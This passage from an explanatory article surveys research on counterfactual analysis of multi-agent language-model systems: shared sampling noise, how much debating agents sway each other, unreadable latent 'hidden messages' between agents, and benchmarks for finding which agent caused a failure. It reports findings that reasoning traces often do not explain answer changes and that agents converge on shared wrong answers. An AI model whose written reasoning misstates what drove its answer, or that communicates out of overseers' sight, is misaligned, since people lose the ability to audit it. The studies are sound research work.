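| Wait | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.60 | 0.5 | −0.09 |
| Run a trial | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.51 | 0.2 | −1.51 |

The analyst originally recommended buying, but with the corrected notes it would have recommended waiting. If the noise for "buy" had been 2.0, the analyst would have recommended buying in both cases. For a longer text, the software repeats these steps for every token.

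If nobody stored the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues' method can infer it from the text by drawing noise values that would have produced the same tokens. Many values fit, so the method gives a probability distribution over counterfactuals.

### Same probabilities, different counterfactuals

Gumbel-max coupling has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that an option can replace the original choice only if its probability has risen by a larger factor than the original choice's, or fallen by a smaller one. In the earlier example, between 20 and 30 of the analyst's 90 recommendations to buy depended on the favourable notes. Gumbel-max coupling puts the number at 20, while assuming that the two sets of draws are independent gives 27.

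With more than two options, the choice of coupling can matter even more. The next table uses probabilities from an example by Oberst and Sontag, with invented recommendations:

| Recommendation | Original notes | Corrected notes |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 25% | 0% |
| Lease | 25% | 25% |
| Run a trial | 30% | 25% |
| Wait | 20% | 50% |

Suppose the analyst recommended leasing. One way to sample is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments as long as the probabilities, draw one random number and see where it lands. Reusing that number gives a counterfactual, but the answer depends on the order of the segments. Another possibility is a maximal coupling, which *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) defines as one that makes the two outcomes match as often as possible. The results are:

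| How the draws are linked | Recommendation with corrected notes |
|---|---|
| One number, segments ordered buy, lease, trial, wait | Trial |
| One number, segments ordered buy, lease, wait, trial | Wait |
| Gumbel-max | Lease (77%) or wait (23%) |
| Maximal coupling | Lease |
| Independent draws | Lease (25%), trial (25%) or wait (50%) |

All five methods produce the same probabilities for each set of notes, so no number of reruns can show which one is right. The first result seems odd because the recommendation switches from leasing to a trial even though the correction makes a trial less likely and leaves leasing equally likely. Counterfactual stability rules out such a switch, which is a reason to prefer Gumbel-max. It is still an assumption, and Chatzi and colleagues cite an argument that its suitability depends on the application.

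Real software uses a particular sampler, so there is a fact about what it would have done with the same random numbers. But with the segment method, that fact could depend on the arbitrary order in which the software lists the tokens. An engineer who wants to know whether the battery price mattered probably doesn't want the answer to depend on this order.

### Using shared noise to measure averages

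Even an engineer who cares only about the average effect can benefit from sharing noise between the two versions of a run. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) points out that this leaves the average effect unchanged but can make the estimate more precise or less so:

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

Here Y₁ is the outcome with the change and Y₀ the outcome without it. The estimate is more precise when the paired runs tend to succeed and fail together. In the earlier example with success rates of 30% and 50%, the variance falls from 0.46 to 0.16 if every run that succeeds with the old notes also succeeds with the corrected ones. A standard error of 5 percentage points then takes 64 pairs of runs instead of 184. This is the best case, and the reduction will usually be smaller in practice.

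Reusing one random seed is often not enough to isolate the effect of a change, because if the change makes a text longer or shorter, later tokens get different random draws. Surio and colleagues solve this by giving each token noise that depends on its turn, line and position. If an agent writes a longer second turn after a change, the third turn still starts with its original noise.

They used the method to train single agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. It reduced the share of decisions given credit with the wrong sign from 21.7% with independent reruns to 6.9%. In a team, the noise would also have to depend on which agent is writing, because a change could lead the orchestrator to call the agents in a different order.

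Shared noise requires control over the sampler, which most hosted models do not offer. It also works best when tools return the same result for the same request. Rounding differences on the server or changes in a tool's results make estimates of average effects less precise but do not bias them. They weaken a claim about a single run more, because the server or the tool, rather than the intervention, may have caused the new outcome.

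### Comparing meanings instead of tokens

Keeping the noise for every token can still produce a strange counterfactual. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but loses everything she loves. When they changed her name to Maeve and kept the noise, the new story began with the same wording, but Maeve was reunited with her lost love. The model's probabilities are sensitive to small changes, so changing a single word can affect details that seem unrelated to it.

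*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem. Suppose an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide, and we want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion. In the lion scene, option 2 is to face the animal. A token-level method makes "2" more likely because the agent chose "2" before, even though that option now means the opposite. The same could happen to an analyst agent if the corrected notes listed its options in a different order.

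Their solution is to compare what the actions mean:

1. Label the original action with a category, such as "cautious", and infer what noise at the level of categories could have produced it.
2. Keep that noise and work out how likely each category is in the new situation.
3. Choose among the new actions according to how well they fit those categories and how likely the model is to take them.

In the lion scene, this favours the cautious options, 1 and 3. The method may need many samples from the model, but it needs nothing else, so it also works with hosted models.

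The researchers tested the method on 250 short biographies by GPT-2 XL, a small, old model. They altered the model's internal processing to make it write about women instead of men, and checked whether the person's most likely profession changed. It changed in 40% of cases with the token-level method and in 4% with categories based on professions.

The second method is designed to preserve the profession, so we would expect a low rate of change even if the intervention did affect the model's choice of job. The lower figure therefore does not prove that this method is more accurate. The choice of categories is also an assumption. For the bus workflow, "buy" and "wait" would be sensible categories if the council cares only about the decision. If it also cares about the reasons, a recommendation to wait because of the price should count as different from one to wait because of the hills.

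## How much do agents change each other's answers in experiments?

A message can reveal a lot about the agent that wrote it without affecting the agent that reads it. Suppose the researcher in the bus workflow writes optimistic notes whenever it finds a low battery price. Anyone who sees the notes can then guess what the researcher found, but the analyst may make the same recommendation it would have made without them.

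### Signalling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call these two properties positive signalling and positive listening in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent signals if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and it listens if changing the messages it receives changes its behaviour. The researchers trained pairs of small neural networks (not language models) to play simple games in which the networks could send each other symbols. In one scenario, each agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. The signalling was a by-product of the task and the design of the networks. Most measures of communication at the time tested only for signalling.

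Correlating one agent's messages with another's actions can also fail to detect that the second agent is listening. Suppose agent A always announces its next action truthfully. In half the games, agent B does best by copying A, and in the other half by doing the opposite. B uses every announcement, but across all games it chooses each action half the time whatever A announces, so the correlation is zero. Lowe and colleagues therefore hold the game fixed, try each possible message in turn and measure how B's action probabilities change. They call this measure the causal influence of communication.

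Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar calculation to reward agents during training. The influence of agent k's action on agent j is:

influence = D( p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ Σ p(aⱼ | ã, s) × p(ã | s) ), summed over k's possible actions ã

Here, s is what agent j observes, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For example, if j goes north with probability 0.9 after k's actual action but 0.5 on average over k's alternatives, the influence is 0.53 bits. In a game about collecting apples, one rewarded agent learned to move only when pursuing an apple, so its movements revealed apples outside another agent's view. D measures only the size of an effect, so a misleading action can score as highly as a helpful one.

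### Debate compared with separate reflection

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much language models change their answers after reading other agents' responses. They tested three small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on 2,400 questions covering knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety. In each debate, three copies of one model first answered a question separately. In every later round, each copy read the question, its own previous response and the other two copies' previous responses, then answered again. In a control condition called reflection, the copies went through the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses, so any difference between the two conditions comes from reading the other agents.

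To find out when agents changed their minds, the researchers took responses in which an agent's answer differed from its previous one. They removed the reasoning the agent had written in that round and made it answer immediately. The table shows how often this immediate answer matched the one the agent had eventually given:

| Model | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 35.4% |
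| Gemma | 48.5% | 12.6% |

For about two thirds of the answer changes in Qwen's debates, the agent would have given the new answer without writing any of its new reasoning. Someone reading the trace would see the reasoning followed by the new answer and might wrongly assume that the reasoning produced it.

The comparison with reflection is imperfect because it includes only responses that changed. In a debate, the agent's new answer is often already in its context because a peer wrote it. In reflection, the only earlier answer in the context is the one the agent is about to abandon, so an immediate match is less likely. However, differences between questions do not explain the gap. On questions where answers changed in both conditions, the gap was still 40.9 points for Qwen, 15.6 for Llama and 35.9 for Gemma.

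Batra and colleagues also replaced Qwen's reasoning with other text. With neutral filler of the same length, the gap in match rate between debate and reflection was 47 points. With reasoning that Qwen had written for a different question, the gap shrank from 43 points to 4.6. They conclude that unrelated reasoning removes most of the effect. However, the gap shrank mostly because the match rate in reflection rose to 48.0%, while the rate in debate fell only to 52.6%. The unrelated reasoning may have made agents less likely to repeat their previous answer, which would raise the match rate because every response in this comparison ended in a different answer.

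### What makes a message persuasive?

Suppose an agent previously answered X and a peer answered Y. Batra and colleagues measured the peer's pull as:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

In Qwen, showing only the peers' final answers raised m by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of Y over X by about 1.8. Showing only their reasoning raised m by 1.31 (about 3.7 times the odds), and showing both raised it by 1.95 (about 7.0 times). Reasoning accounted for 69% of the sum of the two separate effects in Qwen and 60% in Gemma. But the reasoning-only version left out just the line containing the final answer. Reasoning often reveals the answer anyway, so some of its measured effect probably comes from the answer.

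The separate effects of the answer and the reasoning added up almost exactly to the full effect in Qwen. Their sum was 0.69 below the full effect in Llama, which suggests that each strengthens the other, and 0.43 above it in Gemma, which suggests that they overlap.

Whether a response was labelled as the agent's own or a peer's also affected the agent's answer. The researchers swapped the text labelled as the agent's own previous response with the text labelled as a peer's, keeping the wording of both the same. Labelling a response as the agent's own multiplied the odds that the agent would give the same answer as that response by about 2.1 in Qwen, 3.0 in Llama and 3.7 in Gemma. Moving a response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. The labelling effect fits Pakhomov and Nijkamp's finding that models correct a wrong claim more readily when it does not appear to be their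 own.

In another test, the prompt described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong raised m by 0.56 in Qwen, 0.88 in Llama and 1.91 in Gemma. Changing an ordinary person into a professor raised it less, by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79 respectively. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. A simple classifier could usually detect from Qwen's activations whether the peer was a professor, even though this barely affected the answer.

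### How many independent voters remain?

Debate only slightly improved the groups' accuracy. Compared with a majority vote on the initial answers, three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma. Llama's gain of 0.5 points was not statistically significant. But all three agents in a group gave the same wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma. When a group started with a 2–1 split and ended in agreement, it chose the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time.

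To measure the loss of independence, Batra and colleagues calculated how many independent voters the three agents were worth. Give each of n agents a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every score has variance σ² and every pair of scores has correlation ρ, then:

Var(average score) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of n_eff independent scores would have variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives:

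n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For three agents, this is 3/(1 + 2ρ). It equals 3 if the agents' errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

The researchers continued the debates for twelve rounds on 600 questions. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after debate, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. The corresponding correlations are about 0.90 to 0.97 for debate and 0.21 to 0.38 for reflection. Common causes such as question difficulty are present in both conditions, so the difference is good evidence that the agents influenced each other.

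Debate can lower n_eff without making the answers worse. Agents that always agree, and are right 90% of the time, have an n_eff of 1, but their agreement doesn't help identify which answers are right. In an invented example, three agents answer 100 questions separately and agree on 50, of which 46 are right. After a debate they agree on 98, of which 75 are right. The majority's accuracy may have risen slightly, but a company that automatically accepts unanimous answers would now accept 23 wrong ones instead of 4.

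The sizes of these effects may differ in other systems. The study used models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters and one debate format, in which three copies of the same model read one another's responses. The agents also started with the same question and no private evidence. In a workflow like the bus example, the researcher's notes contain facts that the analyst lacks, so the analyst may benefit much more from following them.

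### Messages without text

Messages can also be latent, like the internal numerical representations that pairs of agents exchanged in Zhang and Emu's experiments. Nobody can read such a message to judge whether it contains anything relevant, so experiments have to establish this. Besides the three settings described earlier, the researchers tested a self-generated message, which makes four:

| Setting | What the receiver gets |
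|---|---|
| No message | Nothing from the sender |
| Other example | The sender's message for a different problem, of similar length |
| Self-generated | A message the receiver produces for itself, using the same amount of computation |
| Current example | The sender's message for the problem in question |

The difference in accuracy between the current-example message and no message is the total effect. It splits exactly into two parts:

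current − none = (other − none) + (current − other)

The first part is what remains when the message is about the wrong problem, and the second is the value of having the right content. The first row of the table shows the two nearly cancelling effects described earlier, and the other rows show how much the two parts vary. All figures are in percentage points:

| Model and benchmark | Total effect | Other − none | Current − other |
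|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

Comparing the sender's message with one the receiver generates itself tests whether the system needs a second agent. On school mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored 2 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, although the difference was not significant. A message with the right content helped on this task, but the receiver could apparently produce an equally good one itself.

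With Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, the receiver scored 10 points higher when given the sender's message than when given its own, but only 1.88 points higher than when given a message about a different problem. The receiver therefore scored about 8 points higher with a message about the wrong problem than with its own message, which is hard to explain as a transfer of information. This test used only 40 problems and ran each once, so a 10-point difference amounts to four problems.

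Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, found much larger effects of content. Diffusion language models start with a masked text and revise it over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. In this study, the sender compressed its internal state into four short lists of numbers, and the receiver used them while working on its own answer. The models themselves stayed fixed, but the researchers trained the connection between them separately for each task. The receiver's accuracy was:

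| Task | No message | Message from another example | Right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of facts (Tiny-A2D) | 8.6% | 9.3% | 72.9% |
| Looking up a code (Dream-7B) | 9.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Science questions (Dream-7B) | 72.6% | 46.8% | 80.8% |

In another test of the first task, the researchers changed a fact that only the sender had. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9%. This is strong evidence that the receiver used the message's content.

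Applying Zhang and Emu's formula to the science questions splits the gain of 8.2 points into −25.8 and +34.0. The −25.8 probably reflects the receiver following messages that pointed to wrong answers, and not just the effect of receiving a message. Where possible, the researchers chose the other message from a question with a different answer, and they had trained the messages for this task to preserve the answer's label. This is clearer in the code task, where misleading messages reduced accuracy to zero, well below guessing. Some of the −6.17 that Zhang and Emu found could also come from misleading content, because a message from another example controls for length and format but isn't always neutral.

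The timing of a message could matter more than the number of messages. In the code task, one agent knew which entry it needed and the other had the table, so they had to exchange a request and a reply. A single transfer just before the final answer gave only 10.8% accuracy. In the science questions, each agent had one of two supporting facts and could understand it alone. A single late transfer gave 87.8% accuracy on these questions, compared with 80.8% for four exchanges.

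The training probably explains much of the size of these effects. Connections trained for one task gave no detectable benefit on other tasks, so the study does not show that agents could use such messages without training.

### When is agreement evidence?

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* describes CAGE-CAL, a method for estimating how likely a panel's most common answer is to be right. The panels drew on 20 agents, made by combining four models with five prompting styles. The agents answered the same questions separately and in four arrangements where they could communicate. In debate, every agent reads all the others' first answers before answering again. In a chain, each agent reads all the earlier answers. In a hub, one agent reads the answers of all the others, which work separately. In a tree, agents pass their answers upwards in pairs.

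The researchers compared each agent's answer in an arrangement with its answer to the same question when it worked alone. These are the results for two of the five benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and GSM8K, which tests school mathematics:

| Arrangement | TruthfulQA: right answers that became wrong | TruthfulQA: wrong answers that became right | GSM8K: right answers that became wrong | GSM8K: wrong answers that became right |
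|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 25.6% | 11.1% | 5.9% | 54.7% |
| Chain | 31.7% | 9.5% | 6.1% | 54.5% |
| Hub | 23.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 24.9% |

The paper treats these changes as effects of communication, but the hub row suggests that many of them are random. In a hub, all but one of the agents answer without reading the others, yet 23.1% of right answers on TruthfulQA became wrong. The hub therefore works much like a placebo replay. On TruthfulQA, the chain turned about 9 more of every 100 right answers wrong than the hub did. On GSM8K, debate turned no more right answers wrong than the hub did, but it corrected about 30 more of every 100 wrong ones.

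Communication also made agents more likely to be right or wrong together. The correlation between two agents' results was about 12 percentage points higher in debate than when they worked separately, and 18 points higher in a chain. Answers with the same share of votes can therefore have different chances of being right. In a chain on TruthfulQA, the vote share overstated that chance. When agents worked separately on GSM8K, it understated the chance because their wrong answers were spread over many numbers.

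CAGE-CAL builds one graph of the panel after communication and another of the same agents working separately:

1. Each node describes an agent's answer, its confidence and whether it sided with the majority.
2. Each link records whether the two agents could communicate and how often they were right or wrong together on similar past questions. Groups connect agents that share a model, a prompting style or an answer.
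3. A neural network summarises both graphs and the difference between them, and estimates the probability that the majority's answer is right.

In the terms used for single cases earlier, this is not a strict counterfactual, because the agents' random draws differ between the two runs.

The paper tests the estimates using calibration error and AUROC. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

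| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 18.04 | 72.80% |
| Share of votes, rescaled | 6.98 | 72.58% |
| Best earlier trained method | 7.08 | 73.46% |
| CAGE-CAL | 5.56 | 83.61% |

Rescaling the votes removed most of the calibration error without using any information about communication. The larger improvement was in separating right answers from wrong ones, but the comparison with the silent panel contributed little. A version with only the graph after communication had an AUROC of 81.25%, and adding the silent panel's graph raised it to 81.89%, an increase smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Most of the benefit came from knowing more about the panel, including which agents tend to fail together.

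CAGE-CAL also worked well on arrangements it was not trained on, with an AUROC of 82.21%. Using it to choose among the five arrangements' answers to each question gave an accuracy of 67.23%, compared with 65.18% for the best single arrangement on each benchmark. This requires running the panel in all five arrangements for each question.

### Following a message inside the receiver

The experiments so far mostly change what an agent reads and observe what it answers. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can also test where in the model the effect occurs. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, ran a receiver three times on the same task:

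1. The receiver reads the original message, and the researchers record its activations.
2. The researchers remove the message or shuffle its words.
3. They leave the message removed or shuffled, but replace some of the activations with those from the first run.

The replaced activations were those of fixed text after the message, at regularly spaced layers. On questions with two possible answers, replacing them reproduced over 96% of the answer changes that the message had caused. Activations recorded with a different message reproduced 41% in Gemma-3-4B and 55% in Qwen3-4B. Some successes with the wrong message are unsurprising, because when there are only two answers, any push towards the other one can be enough.

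A high recovery rate is partly a consequence of the method. Meng and colleagues prove that replacing one layer's activations for the message and all later text must reproduce the original scores exactly. The 96% recovery therefore shows that a limited selection of activations carries almost the whole effect, but not what those activations represent.

Averages can also hide complete failure, as the researchers show with an example. Suppose the receiver favours answer B over answer A by 2 points in each of two tasks. The message shifts its scores towards A by 1 point in the first task and 3 in the second, so only the second answer changes. The replaced activations shift the scores by 3 points in the first task and 1 in the second, so only the first answer changes. The average shift is 2 points in both cases, which looks like perfect recovery, but the replaced activations give a different final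 answer from the message in both tasks.

The activations did help in choosing messages. A small program used the changes in activations to decide which of two messages the receiver should read, if any. On questions that require combining several facts, this raised accuracy by 4.4 to 7.2 points compared with sending both. A similar program that used the activations before and after the message, but not the change between them, was only 0.8 to 2.4 points less accurate.

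Tests that intervene inside a model can also miss one of the paths by which a peer's message affects the answer. Batra and colleagues blocked the attention mechanism, which lets later text draw on earlier text, from reaching the peers' messages. This removed the whole effect in Llama and Gemma but only 80% of it in Qwen. In 24 of Qwen's 32 layers, information about earlier text travels in a running summary that the block does not affect. The estimate for Llama was 132%, because blocking attention had a larger effect than replacing the message with filler, so these percentages are not shares of a fixed total.

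### Results that depend on the model

The same kind of message can help one model and harm another. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, 5.7% of messages corrected a wrong answer from Qwen3-4B and 1.2% made a correct one wrong, so its accuracy rose on average. The messages lowered Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy. Zhang and Emu found that the effect reversed between two sizes of the same model.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested pairs of agents in repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before each round, the agents could send each other a nonbinding one-sentence message. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, messages reduced how often agents switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. But messages made switching more common in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting. All five used prompts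 that described the game as a social or team situation.

The researchers then replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. The table shows how much each message reduced the expected rate of switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. A negative number means the message increased that rate.

| Latest message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
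| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

In Qwen, the real message had a clearly larger effect than unrelated text. In Falcon, unrelated text had about the same effect as a real message, so a test that only deleted the message would have wrongly suggested that the model was using the message's content.

The effect of authorship also seems to depend on the situation. In Lorè and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's own message reduced switching by 13.1 points when it was labelled as the partner's, while the partner's message reduced switching by only 4.4 points when it was labelled as Qwen's. But in the debates, text influenced an agent more when it carried the agent's own name. These results do not contradict each other, since the first concerns how steadily an agent acts and the second concerns which of two answers it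 prefers. Neither supports the claim that agents generally pay more attention to their own words or to other agents' words.

The results for Granite show the limits of testing one message at a time. Removing the latest message from Granite's partner made almost no difference, but allowing messages throughout the game reduced switching by 73.5 points. The effect may have built up over several rounds, or it may have come from the messages Granite wrote itself. Telling these explanations apart would require replaying whole games in which Granite only sends messages or only receives them.

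## Can the agent and step that caused a failure be found?

After a failed run, an engineer usually wants to know which agent to repair and where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can work this out. It introduced Who&When, the collection of failed runs used to score several of the methods in earlier sections.

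### The decisive step

In Who&When, exactly one agent acts at each step. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Keep everything before step t, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and let the run continue. Call the new run τ′. Then:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and 0 otherwise

A mistake with Δ(i, t) = 1 is a decisive error. If a run has several, the benchmark counts the earliest, and the step where it occurs is the decisive step. In the bus workflow, if correct notes would have led to a good report, the decisive step is the one where the researcher wrote its notes, even if the analyst made matters worse afterwards.

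The definition is vague about what happens after the correction. Later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which could mean that later agents respond to the corrected step, or that someone also fixes their mistakes. Suppose the researcher gives a wrong price and the writer, for an unrelated reason, leaves out the recommendation. Correcting the price alone would not save the report, so the wrong price is decisive only under the second reading, where someone also fixes the writer's mistake. The definition also assigns each corrected run a single outcome, although the same correction might succeed in only six out of ten reruns.

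An algorithm designed 126 of the 127 systems in the dataset, each for a single question. Each of these systems contributes one failed run of at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs, of up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs. They marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain and discussed these until they agreed.

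The experts read the logs and checked web pages, but they did not correct steps and rerun the systems, so their labels are informed guesses about whether correcting a given step would have saved the run. When a run contained several mistakes, they looked for the most severe one, which isn't necessarily the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run.

### How well do models match the labels?

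Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having GPT-4o read a log. It could read the whole log at once. It could read one step at a time and stop at the first step it considered a mistake. Or it could decide which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on until one step remained. These are averages over both groups of runs, with and without the correct answer to the task in the prompt:

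| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent, but it found the step less often than random choice did.

Later methods have about doubled the best step score on the automatically designed systems and more than tripled it on the hand-built one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists published scores of up to 51.6% on the automatically designed systems, from a method called RAFFLES, and up to 29.3% on the hand-built one, from CHIEF. The competitor of CHIEF that repeatedly reran the systems scored 41% on the hand-built one.

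Such scores depend heavily on the test conditions. CHIEF, for example, was given the correct answer to each task and did worse without it. An engineer has those answers when testing a system on a benchmark, but probably not when investigating a complaint from the town council.

The layout of the log also affects step accuracy. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps and added a short reminder of the annotators' guidelines to the prompt. GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-built runs rose from 6% to 24%. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) removed the step numbers from their own method. Its step accuracy on the automatically designed systems fell from 47.5% to 17.8%, while its agent accuracy hardly changed. Models in the early tests may often have found the right passage but miscounted its position.

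### When was the run past saving?

TraceElephant, a benchmark that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t fails

The two definitions can name different steps. Suppose the bus workflow also has a reviewer agent:

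| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The researcher copies an outdated battery price into its notes |
| 2 | The analyst relies on the price and recommends buying |
| 3 | The reviewer, whose job is to check the figures, approves the recommendation |
| 4 | The writer drafts the report |

If the right price in step 1 would have led to a good report, the researcher at step 1 is responsible for the failure under Who&When's definition. Under TraceElephant's definition, the reviewer at step 3 is responsible, because until then the reviewer could still have caught the error. An engineer might want both answers, to learn where the error entered and which safeguard failed.

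TraceElephant's definition is hard to apply literally to language models. A sampler gives almost any text some small probability, so the writer in step 4 could in principle notice the wrong price by itself. Failure would then become inevitable only when the run ends. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering each agent's role. If a later agent is supposed to check for an error, the run counts as recoverable until that agent misses it. The label therefore depends on a judgement about what each agent should have done, and such judgements are part of what separates responsibility from causation.

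TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs, 176 from multi-agent systems and 44 from a single agent that repairs software. Unlike Who&When, it records what each agent read as well as what it wrote, and it includes the software needed to rerun each task. A method that could look up details in the full records found the step that caused the failure in about 30% of runs, compared with 17% when given only the agents' outputs.

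The best method chose candidate steps from the records, then tested them by rerunning the system from those steps. When given the correct answer to the task, it found the right step in 33.3% of runs and the right agent in 66.7%. Without the answer, it found the right step in 27.6%. Step accuracy was only about 3 points lower for the same kind of method without reruns. Early errors seem to be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, step accuracy was 8% when the labelled step was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third.

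### Imagined and executed corrections

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced human labelling with two automated techniques. Counterfactual replay changes a step in a failed run and reruns the system to see whether the outcome changes. Programmed fault injection adds a mistake to a run at a known step. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the resulting labels, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Its feedback also improved the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%.

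Labels made by injecting mistakes can rest on an experiment instead of a reader's judgement. But an injected mistake caused a failure only if the run would have succeeded without it. Injected mistakes also may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

Abduct-Act-Predict, the method that lost so much accuracy without step numbers, runs nothing. A single prompt takes a language model through three stages:

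1. Abduct: suggest a hidden reason for an agent's action, such as a false assumption.
2. Act: write the action the agent should have taken.
3. Predict: imagine the next three to five turns after the correction and decide whether the task would now succeed.

The model then names the earliest step whose correction it predicts would make the run succeed. Removing the prediction stage lowered step accuracy by 7 points on the automatically designed systems and by 12 on the hand-built one, so predicting the consequences of a correction helps match the labels. But the annotators also had to predict these consequences, so they and the model can agree on a correction that would fail if someone tried it.

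The method's reported 29.3% accuracy on the hand-built runs is also uncertain. In another comparison in the same paper, a version that seems to match the final design scored 23.1%. Weng and colleagues state that an AI system did about 95% of the work on the paper, and they advise readers to treat the findings with caution.

CausalFlow, which works with a single agent, carries out some of its corrections. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes up to three small edits. The program substitutes each edit in turn, recomputes everything after it and checks the result. The step gets a score of 1 if any edit leads to success and 0 otherwise. If several edits work, the program keeps the smallest. Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures across four sets of tasks.

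Only some of these repairs were checked with a real rerun. In the programming tasks, the software ran the corrected code against tests. In the two sets of web search tasks, a language model predicted whether the edited run would have succeeded. For school mathematics, the paper describes the check as real execution in one place and as prediction in another. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand in each set of web tasks and confirmed about 9 in 10.

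The model that proposed the edits also received the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate on the harder web questions fell by 21 percentage points from 21.9%. Many of these edits probably worked because they introduced the answer, which could make a failed run succeed when added at almost any step, including a step without a mistake.

On the programming tasks, CausalFlow got 41% of the failed programs to pass the tests, while asking the model to criticise and rewrite its own solution fixed 80%. The rewrites changed much more of the text, so it is harder to tell from them where the original program went wrong.

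### DoVer's repairs

DoVer, short for "do, then verify", tests a diagnosis by rerunning a multi-agent system with a change. It works in four stages:

1. A language model divides the log into trials. A trial starts when the orchestrator makes a plan and ends when it makes a new one.
2. For each trial, the model names a suspected agent and step and explains what went wrong.
3. It turns the explanation into an edit, either to the orchestrator's plan or to an instruction the orchestrator gave another agent.
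4. The software restores the system to the point just before the suspected step, inserts the edit and lets all the agents continue.

Ma and colleagues ran each edit three times to reduce the influence of chance. Who&When's published logs lack the information needed to restore a run, so the researchers reran the tasks in Magentic-One and collected new failures. The tasks came from AssistantBench and GAIA, two benchmarks for AI assistants. A second system, built with different software, solved mathematics problems from the GSMPlus benchmark.

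A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed, but the agents carried out the edit in at least two reruns, the verdict depends on progress, which a language model measures by comparing each run with up to five milestones taken from a human solution. Further progress of about 20%, or one milestone, counts as partial validation, and anything less counts as refutation. All other results are inconclusive.

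| Tasks | Edits tested | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
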